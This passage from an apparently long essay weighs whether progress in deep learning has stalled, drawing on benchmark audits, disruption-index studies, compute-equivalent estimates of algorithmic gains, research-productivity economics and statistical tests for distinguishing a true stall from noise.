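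Whether newer models appear to cope better with unfamiliar images depends on the scale used to compare them. Recht and colleagues found that their results fit a straight line better on a probit scale, which uses the normal curve to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the gain from AlexNet to the best model is 0.79 on the old images and 0.74 on the new ones. The gain on the new images is therefore about 94% of the gain on the old ones, whereas on the ordinary percentage scale it is slightly more than 100%.

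The fall in scores seems to come mainly from harder images. When the team kept only the photographs that most workers had agreed on, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. When they chose photographs meant to match the original test, it was 12 points lower. That 14-point difference is as large as the range in accuracy across nearly all the networks they tested that came after AlexNet.

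The experiment could not rule out that reusing the old test had inflated every model's score by the same amount. It covered only image labelling, and it did not equalise tuning or compute. It shows that the systems of 2018 were much better than those of 2012, but not how much of the improvement came from better ideas.

### Stalled subfields and overall progress

The ImageNet result and the audits that found little progress are compatible because they compare different things. Musgrave and colleagues had to give every loss function the same network to find out which loss was best, but this excluded gains from better networks, which all the losses could share. Suppose better networks add three points a year to every method in a field, while rival methods never differ by more than a fifth of a point. An audit that uses one network throughout will show almost no progress over ten years, even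 though the field's systems have gained 30 points.

Several of the audited fields gained from better models. Search improved when researchers adopted BERT, metric learning gained more from a change of network than from 13 years of new losses, and a better network design usually improved efficiency more than pruning did. Optimizers probably matter little to the overall pace of progress. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 2.8 a year, the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, then a 1.3-fold speed-up from a better optimizer equals about three months of progress.

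Evidence for Premise 2 would have to come from whole systems, with the networks, data and compute people actually used. The audits support the narrower claim that many published methods improved little or not at all on the methods they were supposed to replace. This is a reason not to treat each new method as a discovery, and it is consistent with the idea that a few shared changes produced most of the gains.

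The audited fields are also not a random sample, because researchers usually audit a field when they already suspect a problem, as Lin did with neural search. A typical field may have fewer problems. The evidence from recommender research is still the hardest to dismiss, because the auditors compared complete systems and the older, simpler ones usually performed better.

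## Whether ground-breaking discoveries have kept coming

Premise 1 of the stall argument is that ground-breaking discoveries arrive about as often as before. Counting new methods cannot test this premise, because the audits showed that many published methods are not improvements. People have tried to decide which discoveries were ground-breaking by asking experts, studying citations and measuring how much each discovery improved performance, but these approaches give different answers.

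### Experts and prizes

The simplest approach is to ask experts to list the ground-breaking discoveries. Nearly all of them would include AlexNet, but the less famous entries would depend on each expert's field and on how important a discovery has to be to count. Recent work is also at a disadvantage, as the Nobel Prizes show. Until the 1970s, about 90% of the papers behind the science prizes were less than 20 years old when the prize was awarded, but by 2015 only about half were. Either fewer recent discoveries deserve a prize, or the committees are still working through a backlog of older ones.

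Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen tried to compare the decades directly by having scientists compare Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields, according to their account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). A physicist might have to choose between the Compton effect and giant magnetoresistance. Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s highest and later ones generally lower. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century rated higher than those from the first, with no clear trend after 1950. This seems to be the work that Chollet described as showing flat significance, a description that fits chemistry and medicine since 1950 better than physics.

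The survey can show whether prizewinning discoveries have become less important, but not whether they have become rarer, because the committees award about the same number of prizes every year. It also stops at the end of the 1980s, since only three discoveries made after 1990 had won a prize when the survey was done. The method needs decades of hindsight, so it cannot yet show much about deep learning since 2012.

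### Citations and disruption

Citations accumulate faster than prizes, but older papers have had longer to collect them, and researchers often stop citing an idea once everybody knows it. A highly cited paper may also extend existing work rather than replace it. The disruption index tries to separate the two. For a given paper, let *a* be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The index is

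*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

A paper's disruption score is close to 1 if later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it was based on, and negative if they usually cite both. *Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts* reports that the most-cited papers in computer science and physics tend to be less disruptive, so disruption scores and citation counts would produce different lists of discoveries.

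A 2023 study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. It found, according to *In search of innovative potential*, that average disruption had fallen in all disciplines since the Second World War. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, *b* and *c* are zero, and a single citation gives it the highest possible score. Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and found that 93 had references in the original. These faulty records had become rarer over time, and without them the decline in papers' average disruption almost disappeared.

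In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that their critics' data included millions of editorials, books and other items that were not research, among them 456 *For Dummies* guides. After removing every paper without references, they still found that average disruption fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied their critics' statistical correction to the original data, the disruption index fell by 0.082. Most papers score close to zero, so a difference of this size separates a median paper from one at the 93rd percentile. The reply makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to faulty records.

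It is also unclear whether the index measures discovery. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three relevant later papers scores 0.33 if two cite it without citing its references and one cites both. Such a paper would not usually be considered a breakthrough. They also ranked countries by the share of their papers with a positive score. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China came 66th with 26.9%. They suspect that the index partly reflects citation habits in small or poorly funded research systems.

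*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, including Park, Leahey and Funk, 2026) collects 105 studies, the large majority of which reported a decline in disruption. Some used the text of patents or the features of products instead of citations. But the evidence on AI is mixed, with one study finding that disruption in AI research rose after 2014 and another that it fell in AI patents over the past two decades.

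The inventory also includes a study of 41 million papers that measures both the share and the number of disruptive papers. The share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Premise 1 is about the number, so a falling share does not contradict it. If the disruption index is valid, science as a whole has produced highly disruptive papers at a steady rate while the volume of other work has grown.

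### What a short list can show

Suppose an expert's list has ten discoveries from one decade and seven from the next. If the true rate did not change, each of the 17 was equally likely to fall in either decade. Chance alone would then produce a drop at least this large about 31% of the time (41,226 / 131,072).

The same list is also consistent with large changes in the rate of discovery. The 95% confidence interval for the second decade's true rate runs from about a quarter to twice the first decade's rate. Even if a list had ten discoveries in each decade, the true rate could have fallen by 60%. A short list is therefore weak evidence that discoveries have slowed or that they have not.

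How long would the list have to be? If discoveries arrive independently, the square root of their number has a standard deviation of about one half, however many there are. This gives a simple estimate of the number needed in the first decade:

*N* ≈ 3.9 / (1 − √*q*)²

where *q* is the second decade's true rate divided by the first's. With this many, a test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a 30% fall takes about 150 discoveries in the first decade, and detecting a halving takes about 46. With only ten, a test would miss a 30% fall about nine times out of ten.

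One discovery often leads to others, so discoveries aren't independent and tend to come in clusters. This makes the counts vary more, so the lists would need to be even longer. A list of 150 would also have to include many discoveries that few people would call ground-breaking.

### More discoveries, less progress

Even a perfect count of discoveries could be misleading. Suppose the first discovery in a field takes a decade and advances the field by one unit. The second takes another half a decade and adds half a unit, the third takes a further third of a decade and adds a quarter, and so on. The wait for each discovery is shorter than the last, but each discovery is worth half as much as the one before it.

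| Decade | New discoveries | Progress added | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Third | 7 | 0.248 | 1.998 |
| Fourth | 20 | 0.002 | just under 2 |

Total progress can never exceed two units. Someone counting discoveries would think the field had sped up enormously in the fourth decade, when it had almost stopped.

Perhaps nobody would call the later discoveries ground-breaking. If a discovery must be worth at least a sixteenth of a unit to count, there are five, each arriving after a shorter wait than the last, and then no more. The count accelerates until it stops, so an observer couldn't tell from the count that it was about to stop. The observer might then lower the threshold to include the next discovery, and the list would seem to continue as before.

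The decline can also be much more gradual. If each discovery is worth 1% less than the one before, progress per decade rises until about the 100th discovery, then falls even though discoveries keep arriving faster. In the stall argument, deep learning has reached this later stage, with plenty of discoveries but little improvement. To find out whether it has, we have to measure the size of its discoveries.

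### The size of AlexNet

AlexNet had an immediate effect on image recognition. AI Impacts compared its result with the progress between the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet contests. Measured by error rate, the share of images labelled wrongly, AlexNet's improvement was equal to three years of progress at that earlier pace. It was equal to four years on a logarithmic scale, and six using the reciprocal of the error rate.

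If progress happened to be slow between those two contests, AlexNet's jump looks larger than it should. A jump of three to six years of progress is still big, but less dramatic than AlexNet's reputation suggests. AlexNet's importance includes both its effect on the score and its influence on later work, which was probably larger, since researchers spent the following years improving networks of the same kind.

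### A few changes behind most efficiency gains

For language models, researchers often express the size of a discovery as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs ten times as much compute as the new one to reach the same performance, the gain is 10×. One study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later investigated which discoveries were responsible.

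They first took a small, modern Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Most of the changes gave a gain of less than 2×. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them would have given 21.7×, but the tested changes together, including the move to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave 7.9×. Even with generous estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total was less than 100×.

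They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The reducible loss fell as compute to the power of −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in a Transformer's compute takes about a 24-fold increase for an LSTM to match, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77× at the compute levels of 2017. Extending the curves to 2023 gives:

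| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× |
| A better balance of model size and data | 3.7× |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The second change is a switch from a 2020 recipe for using extra compute, which put most of it into more weights, to the 2022 Chinchilla recipe, which increases weights and training data in equal proportion. The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

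These changes were few, but their effect could look like a steady stream of discoveries. As developers spent more on compute, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM kept growing, so a researcher measuring progress against old models would record new gains every year. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same algorithm. Their measured efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes an older review of fields such as chess and Go, which found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over several years. For language models at least, though, a smooth trend is poor evidence that discoveries keep coming.

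The exact figures are very uncertain. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the paper for extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at a level of compute they had tested, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two main changes still explained most of the total in every case.

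The list of important changes may be slightly too short, though. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, with a constant 2× gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later estimates of 7× and 20×, and in both the gain grows with compute.

Some of the progress may have come from better data rather than from discoveries. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. At a fixed, small amount of compute, the newest data gave a 12× gain and the newest methods 3.7×. The data gains came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, which few people would call ground-breaking. The models were small and the tests easy, and Patel and Han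 caution that data quality may matter less to large models. They also think the methods helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which this comparison doesn't measure.

If the value of a discovery grows with compute, people may also recognise it late. At the smallest scales in these experiments, the Transformer's advantage was less than a tenth of what it would have been at 2017 compute. A researcher with little compute could easily mistake such a method for a minor improvement. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) notes that a method may even make performance worse at first and help only with more compute. Recent discoveries may therefore prove larger than they look today, or smaller if their advantage shrinks with scale, as Muon's did in the first optimizer audit.

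### Reasoning models and later discoveries

Reasoning models meet the definition of a ground-breaking discovery because they changed what developers built afterwards. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of difficult science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Across several models and tests, Epoch AI's central estimate is 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×.

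For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to extra thinking time. Mathematics scores improved a great deal, but about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. The average probably overstates reasoning models' improvement, because they do best on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and developers often choose such tasks as benchmarks.

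Epoch AI suggests that reasoning was plausibly a larger advance than the Transformer on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 77× for the Transformer at 2017 compute suggests the opposite, but they measured pretraining loss, which would show no gain from the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. No one has compared the two discoveries on a common scale.

No later discovery has a published effect of similar size. Muon and Hyperball, the optimizers tested in 2025 and 2026, made training at most about 1.3 times as fast, which is typical of the small changes Gundlach and colleagues tested. Better data has continued to help, but Patel and Han estimate its average contribution at about 1.5× a year. As part of its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI developed ways to train models on tasks whose answers are hard to check. These methods could become important,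 but there is no public estimate of their compute-equivalent gain.

This is weak evidence that discoveries have slowed, because two years is a short time and the importance of a new method may not yet be clear. Companies also do not publish everything they find. Wu and colleagues' inventory includes a study which found that after AI researchers moved from universities to industry, their published work became less cited, less disruptive and less novel. Secrecy could explain some of that decline. If it does, public lists will miss more discoveries as more research moves into companies.

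If a ground-breaking discovery must be worth at least 10×, the public record for language models from 2012 to 2026 contains the Transformer, reasoning models and possibly mixture-of-experts. Even if all three had come in the first half of that period, that would not show that discoveries had slowed, because at a constant rate it would happen by chance one time in eight.

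## Whether research effort buys less progress than it did

A field can keep progressing at the same pace while each researcher achieves less, as long as it keeps adding researchers. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by research effort. If effort doubles every three years while the rate of progress stays constant, research productivity halves every three years. The field has not stalled in this example, but maintaining its pace requires exponential growth in effort, which cannot continue forever.

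### The research-productivity equation

Economists describe the link between effort and progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho write it as

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^λ / *A*^β

*A* is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, *I* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep the technology growing exponentially.

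For growth to stay steady, *I*^λ has to rise as fast as *A*^β. The technology then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of effort, and economists call this ratio the return to research effort. If effort doubles every three years, the technology doubles every 18 months with a return of 2, every three years with a return of 1, and every six years with a return of 0.5. Research productivity halves every three years in all three cases. When progress is steady, the fall in productivity therefore reflects only how fast effort is growing, not how hard ideas are to find.

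If effort stops growing, progress slows gradually. Starting from a growth rate of *g*, the rate falls by half after 1/(β × *g*) years.

### Computer chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2020) provides the best-known evidence. It measures effort as the number of researchers that research spending could hire at the wages of highly educated workers. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year while effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. In the US economy as a whole, it fell by a factor of 41 after the 1930s, or about 5% a year.

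Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy because chip companies kept adding researchers, even though chip research had much milder diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. If chip companies had held research effort constant, the growth rate of chip density would have taken about 14 years to halve, according to the formula above.

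The decline had exceptions. Years of life saved per clinical trial in cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling, and productivity in cotton growing increased on one of two measures.

Some critics accept these figures but reject the explanation. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues that good ideas may be as easy to find as ever, while regulation and slow adoption keep them from raising output, or researchers duplicate more of one another's work. Many combinations of these causes fit the data, and Bloom and colleagues assume that the whole decline comes from ideas getting harder to find (β). The objection is strong for the economy as a whole but weaker for chips, where they counted transistors directly. Even there, duplicated work could explain part of the decline.

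Another dispute is whether to measure progress in absolute or percentage terms. In an example from What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a cook invents one new recipe a year. The stock of recipes grows by 10% a year when there are ten and by 1% when there are 100, though inventing a recipe is no harder. An OECD essay collection describes the same disagreement about farming, where constant effort raised crop yields by constant absolute amounts, so the growth rate fell.

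*Is Science Slowing Down?* recounts a conference where Michael Webb, who co-wrote the study with Bloom, defended measuring progress in percentages. He argued that a new material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension fits 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. The essay argues in reply that nobody should have expected growth to keep pace with the number of researchers, because the US economy would then be growing by about 50% a year rather than at its 1930 rate of 2%.

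Webb's defence applies to deep learning when research output is measured as training efficiency, since a method that saves 5% of the compute may do so in small and large training runs alike. It applies less well to benchmark scores, where the significance of a one-point gain depends on the starting score.

### Researchers and benchmark scores

Tamay Besiroglu made a similar calculation for machine learning in a 2020 master's dissertation covering 93 benchmarks. According to What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in a subfield and progress by benchmark results, then estimated research productivity with a statistical model. In computer vision, the number of authors grew about tenfold while the rate of progress did not increase, so progress per author fell roughly tenfold. Productivity also fell in language processing and in machine learning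 on graphs (networks of linked items, such as the atoms in a molecule). The evidence for these two subfields is thinner, because more than half of the measures were for computer vision.

This supports the idea that progress now takes more effort, but not Premise 2 of the stall argument, because performance kept improving. Counting authors also leaves out compute. If each author had more computing power than before, total effort grew more than tenfold and productivity fell even further. But many of the new authors may have contributed little, in which case effort grew by less.

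Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, count both people and computers. Their model is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

*Y* is research output, *K* is the stock of computing power in the United States, *L* is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and *A* here is the productivity of research. The exponents come from the accounts of research and development firms, not from a fit to the history of AI. These firms spend about 80% of the value they add on staff.

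Computing power doubled about every two years. With an exponent of 0.2, each doubling raises output by only 15%, so doubling output through compute alone takes five doublings, or about ten years. The numbers of AI papers and patents did double about every ten years. Benchmark results improved faster. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, though it also rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks. They suggest that AI was taking a growing share of computing. Revenue at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

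The model fits reasonably well with constant research productivity. This seems to contradict Besiroglu, but the two studies define productivity differently. Suppose a field doubles its staff and computers and publishes twice as many papers, while its systems improve no faster than before. Its productivity is constant if output is measured in papers, but has halved if output is measured by the rate of improvement. The rate of improvement matters more for the argument that progress has stalled.

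Harrison's *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* looked for signs that AI papers take more work than they used to. It examined 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, along with 1,422 prominent preprints, published between 1983 and 2023. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose, which Harrison took as evidence that researchers must master more existing knowledge before they can add to it. A commenter replied that graduate students now have to publish more, which encourages them to collaborate, and that citation norms have also changed. Harrison conceded that the original wording was too strong and that the data only slightly strengthened a view already held on other grounds.

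Crowding could also lower productivity, by reducing λ rather than raising β. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers and found that attention has been narrowing since 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced. An index of how heavily papers concentrate on the same keywords had been flat since 1990, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Of 918,862 moves by researchers between subfields, 54% were into AI.

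Lu and colleagues also count each new noun that becomes established in paper abstracts as a new idea. By this measure, AlexNet and the Transformer each brought a burst of new ideas followed by a decline, which was steeper after the Transformer. The measure is crude, because it can miss a better training method that needs no new noun and count an old idea that has been given a fashionable name. The evidence that attention has narrowed is stronger than the evidence that ideas are running out, but narrower attention does not show that the crowded topics have stopped producing progress.

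### Returns measured by algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress avoids some of these problems because researchers can measure it in compute. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used results from more than 200 language models to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold each year. Later estimates vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly gain at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3.5-fold for the whole development process, including the stages after pretraining. In 2026, Ho raised the estimate for the whole process to 10-fold a year.

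Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn such estimates into a return to research effort. If progress is steady, the return is the logarithm of the yearly gain divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort. They assume that effort triples each year, since the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. With Ho's original estimate, the return is 1. The same calculation for the other estimates gives very different answers:

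| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026), whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 |

For comparison, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of about 5 for computer chips and 0.3 for the US economy. AI research falls between the two on every row, so its diminishing returns do not look unusually severe.

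But steady progress with effort tripling each year means that research productivity falls by two-thirds each year, compared with 6.8% for chips. Algorithmic progress is therefore much more sensitive than chip progress to a pause in the growth of effort. If the return and λ are both 1, freezing all research inputs would halve the rate of algorithmic progress in about 11 months, or longer if λ is lower. For chips, the same slowdown would take 14 years, about 16 times as long. Faster progress in AI accounts for a factor of about three in this difference, and stronger diminishing returns, with β at 1 instead of 0.2, account for a factor of five.

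### Records on a fixed task

Diminishing returns are easiest to see when the goal never changes. Speedrunners try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and websites list every world record. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, analysed 1,731 records in 25 categories. The size of each improvement was roughly proportional to the number of earlier records raised to the power of −0.93, so the tenth improvement was typically about 12% as large as the first.

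They then applied the same method to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks. To allow for the ceiling on scores, they measured gains in the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The exponent was about −0.57, so the tenth improvement was typically 27% as large as the first. At that rate, the first ten improvements add up to 4.6 times the first one, and the next ten add 2.1 times the first one. The total would still grow without limit, as it does for any exponent of −1 or above.

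Erdil and Sevilla took this as a weak sign that the benchmarks were far from saturated, and expected progress to slow as scores neared the best possible. Their data ended in 2021, and no benchmark had more than 13 improvements. They could not rule out that gains shrink exponentially, which would limit the total gain. About 2% of improvements differed from the prediction by a factor of seven or more, so a large gain could still follow a run of small ones.

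Luck alone would also produce shrinking gains if many equally good methods were competing for first place. But with a constant number of attempts per year, the wait for each new record would be about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Erdil and Sevilla found that the waits stayed about the same or lengthened slowly, so either the methods were improving or the number of attempts was growing extremely fast.

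These power laws describe progress per record and do not account for how many people were trying or how hard. Erdil and Sevilla found that a version of the Jones equation fitted the speedrunning data poorly. The results are therefore good evidence that gains on a fixed task shrink, but they do not estimate the return to research effort.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as they can on the same eight graphics processors. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes in January 2025. It has fallen much more slowly since, even in percentage terms. The early gains came partly from adopting years of published improvements that the starting program did not use.

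Cunningham and colleagues report that over a longer period, from 2019 to 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700. That averages about 2.5-fold a year, slightly below Ho's original estimate. A slowdown in the contest would also be weak evidence about the largest models, because a method whose advantage grows with compute, as the Transformer's does, may barely help a model as small as the contest's.

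### People, compute and AI assistance

Any estimate of research productivity depends on what counts as effort. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity for computer chips fell by a factor of 8 to 26, depending on which companies' research they include. Counting only Intel, which was tiny in 1971, gives a factor of 347. Erdil and colleagues warn that this is a general problem in young fields, where a narrow measure of effort starts near zero and so grows much faster than a broad one.

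The number of AI researchers and the amount of compute have grown at similar rates, so it is hard to tell which drives progress. If both triple every year, a model based only on researchers and one based only on compute will fit the past equally well, but their predictions will differ completely if the supply of chips stops growing. Douglas and Verstyuk give compute an exponent of only 0.2. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of METR's time horizon by about 45%, even if the number of researchers kept growing as before. Although the two models predict different measures of progress, they lead to very different expectations about a compute shortage.

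Research spending does not settle the question either. Economists normally divide it by a price index, but nobody has a suitable one for AI, where the price of computing falls quickly and wages do not. Companies also publish little about how they split their research budgets among staff, experiments and AI assistance.

AI assistance now greatly complicates comparisons of research effort and progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

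Cunningham and colleagues calculate growth in total research effort by adding up the logarithmic growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose staff and experimental compute both triple in a year while AI assistance grows 100-fold. If assistance accounts for 5% of spending, total effort grows 3.6-fold, and a threefold gain in efficiency implies a return of about 0.9. At 20%, effort grows sixfold and the same gain implies a return of 0.6. No public data show which share is more accurate.

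Counts of authors and papers are becoming less reliable measures of research effort and progress because researchers now use AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), a review, reports that researchers who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others. This may be partly because productive researchers are more likely to adopt AI. But if AI does part of the work, the number of authors understates the effort behind a paper, and the number of papers can rise without more progress.

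Better records of effort might not be enough. Erdil and colleagues found that in many practical cases, no available measure of effort made the Jones equation fit significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect.

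## How to tell a real stall from noise

Premise 2 of the stall argument, that a decade's change in performance is no larger than noise, needs support from a test that would have found progress if there had been any. A weaker test could miss real progress.

### Statistical power and equivalence

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Suppose a field's best system gains two points a year at first and then only one. Suppose also that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of the variation between runs of coding agents.

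| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Measured score | 41 | 40 | 45 | 45 | 49 | 48 | 51 | 49 | 54 | 54 |

A straight line through the first five measured scores rises by 2.1 points a year, and a line through the last five rises by 1.5. The standard error of the slope through *n* yearly scores is

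*σ* / √(*n*(*n*² − 1) / 12)

or 0.47 points here, so the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is 0.67. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.9 points a year to a rise of 0.7. The measured scores are therefore consistent with progress having sped up by a third, and also with its having almost stopped.

With errors of this size, researchers would detect a complete stop about 85% of the time, but a halved slope only about a third of the time. Averaging four runs each year, or using 16 yearly scores instead of ten, would raise the chance of detecting the halving to about 85%. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all of a year's runs share, for instance when a leading model comes out just after the cut-off date.

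To claim a stall, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the yearly gain is near zero instead of whether it differs from zero. Before looking at the data, they choose a margin, the largest yearly gain they would still call near zero. With a margin of half a point, they can claim a stall only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the recent slope lies between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example, the interval runs from 0.7 to 2.3, so the field has not stalled, though nobody can tell from these scores whether it has slowed.

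Five single scores with this much noise could never pass the equivalence test, because the interval would be about 1.6 points wide and the permitted range is only one point. If progress had stopped, researchers would need one run a year for about ten years, or eight runs a year for five years, to have an 80% chance of showing it.

### A test in six steps

A real stall, noise and a bad scale can all produce the same flat line, but researchers can tell them apart by looking more closely.

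| Step | If progress has stalled | If noise hides progress | If the scale hides progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the scale, and plot the scores on other defensible scales too | Near-zero gains on all of them | Wide error bars on all of them | Flat on one, rising on another |
| 2. Rerun old and new methods with equal tuning | Any lead is smaller than the margin, with narrow error bars | A lead emerges as runs accumulate | New methods make far fewer errors but gain few points |
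| 3. Match compute, or at least record it | More compute brings no gain | More compute brings gains that only averages reveal | More compute lowers the loss but barely moves the score |
| 4. Use fresh tasks that no system has nearly mastered | New systems do no better than old ones | New systems lead on average, but the order varies between small samples | New systems lead clearly |
| 5. Choose the trend test before seeing the data | Later gains stay within the margin | Leaving out a few scores moves or removes the break | The break coincides with a change in the tasks |
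| 6. Check several measures | All flatten at about the same time | Short flat stretches come at unrelated times | One flattens while others rise |

Researchers should compare complete systems as well as single methods, both at equal compute and with the compute that developers used. If a new system beats an old one only because it uses more compute, performance is still improving even though methods have stalled. The equal-compute comparison should be repeated at more than one level of compute, because the advantage of some methods, such as the Transformer, grows with scale.

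Fresh tasks are necessary because scores on a saturated benchmark stay flat whether or not systems are improving. The tasks should also be newer than the training data of every system in the comparison. Otherwise a newer model may do better only because its training data included the answers.

Choosing the trend test in advance stops people from trying different dates and curves until one gives the answer they expected. Modelling choices can change the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that most reasonable changes to the model lower the recent 50% horizons, but many of them raise the 80% horizons. The results generally stay inside METR's confidence intervals, but those are very wide.

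Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a good example of the fifth step. It fitted curves to earlier results and judged them by how well they predicted later ones, with a main forecasting period of six months, chosen beforehand. It found no acceleration on one of its four measures, but warned that this test had limited power to detect a break because it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

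Different measures of progress can disagree widely. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. For 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work was growing much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. Since both measures were still rising, this is evidence that progress was slower than predicted, not that it had stalled.

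### Trend lines with one break

Testing for a stall often means choosing between a straight trend line and a line with one bend:

score = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *k*)

Here *t* is time, *k* is the date of the break, *b* is the slope before it and *b* + *c* is the slope after it. In a stall, *b* + *c* would be close to zero. A straight line is the special case in which *c* is zero, so the bent line always fits at least as well, even when the data are only a straight line plus noise.

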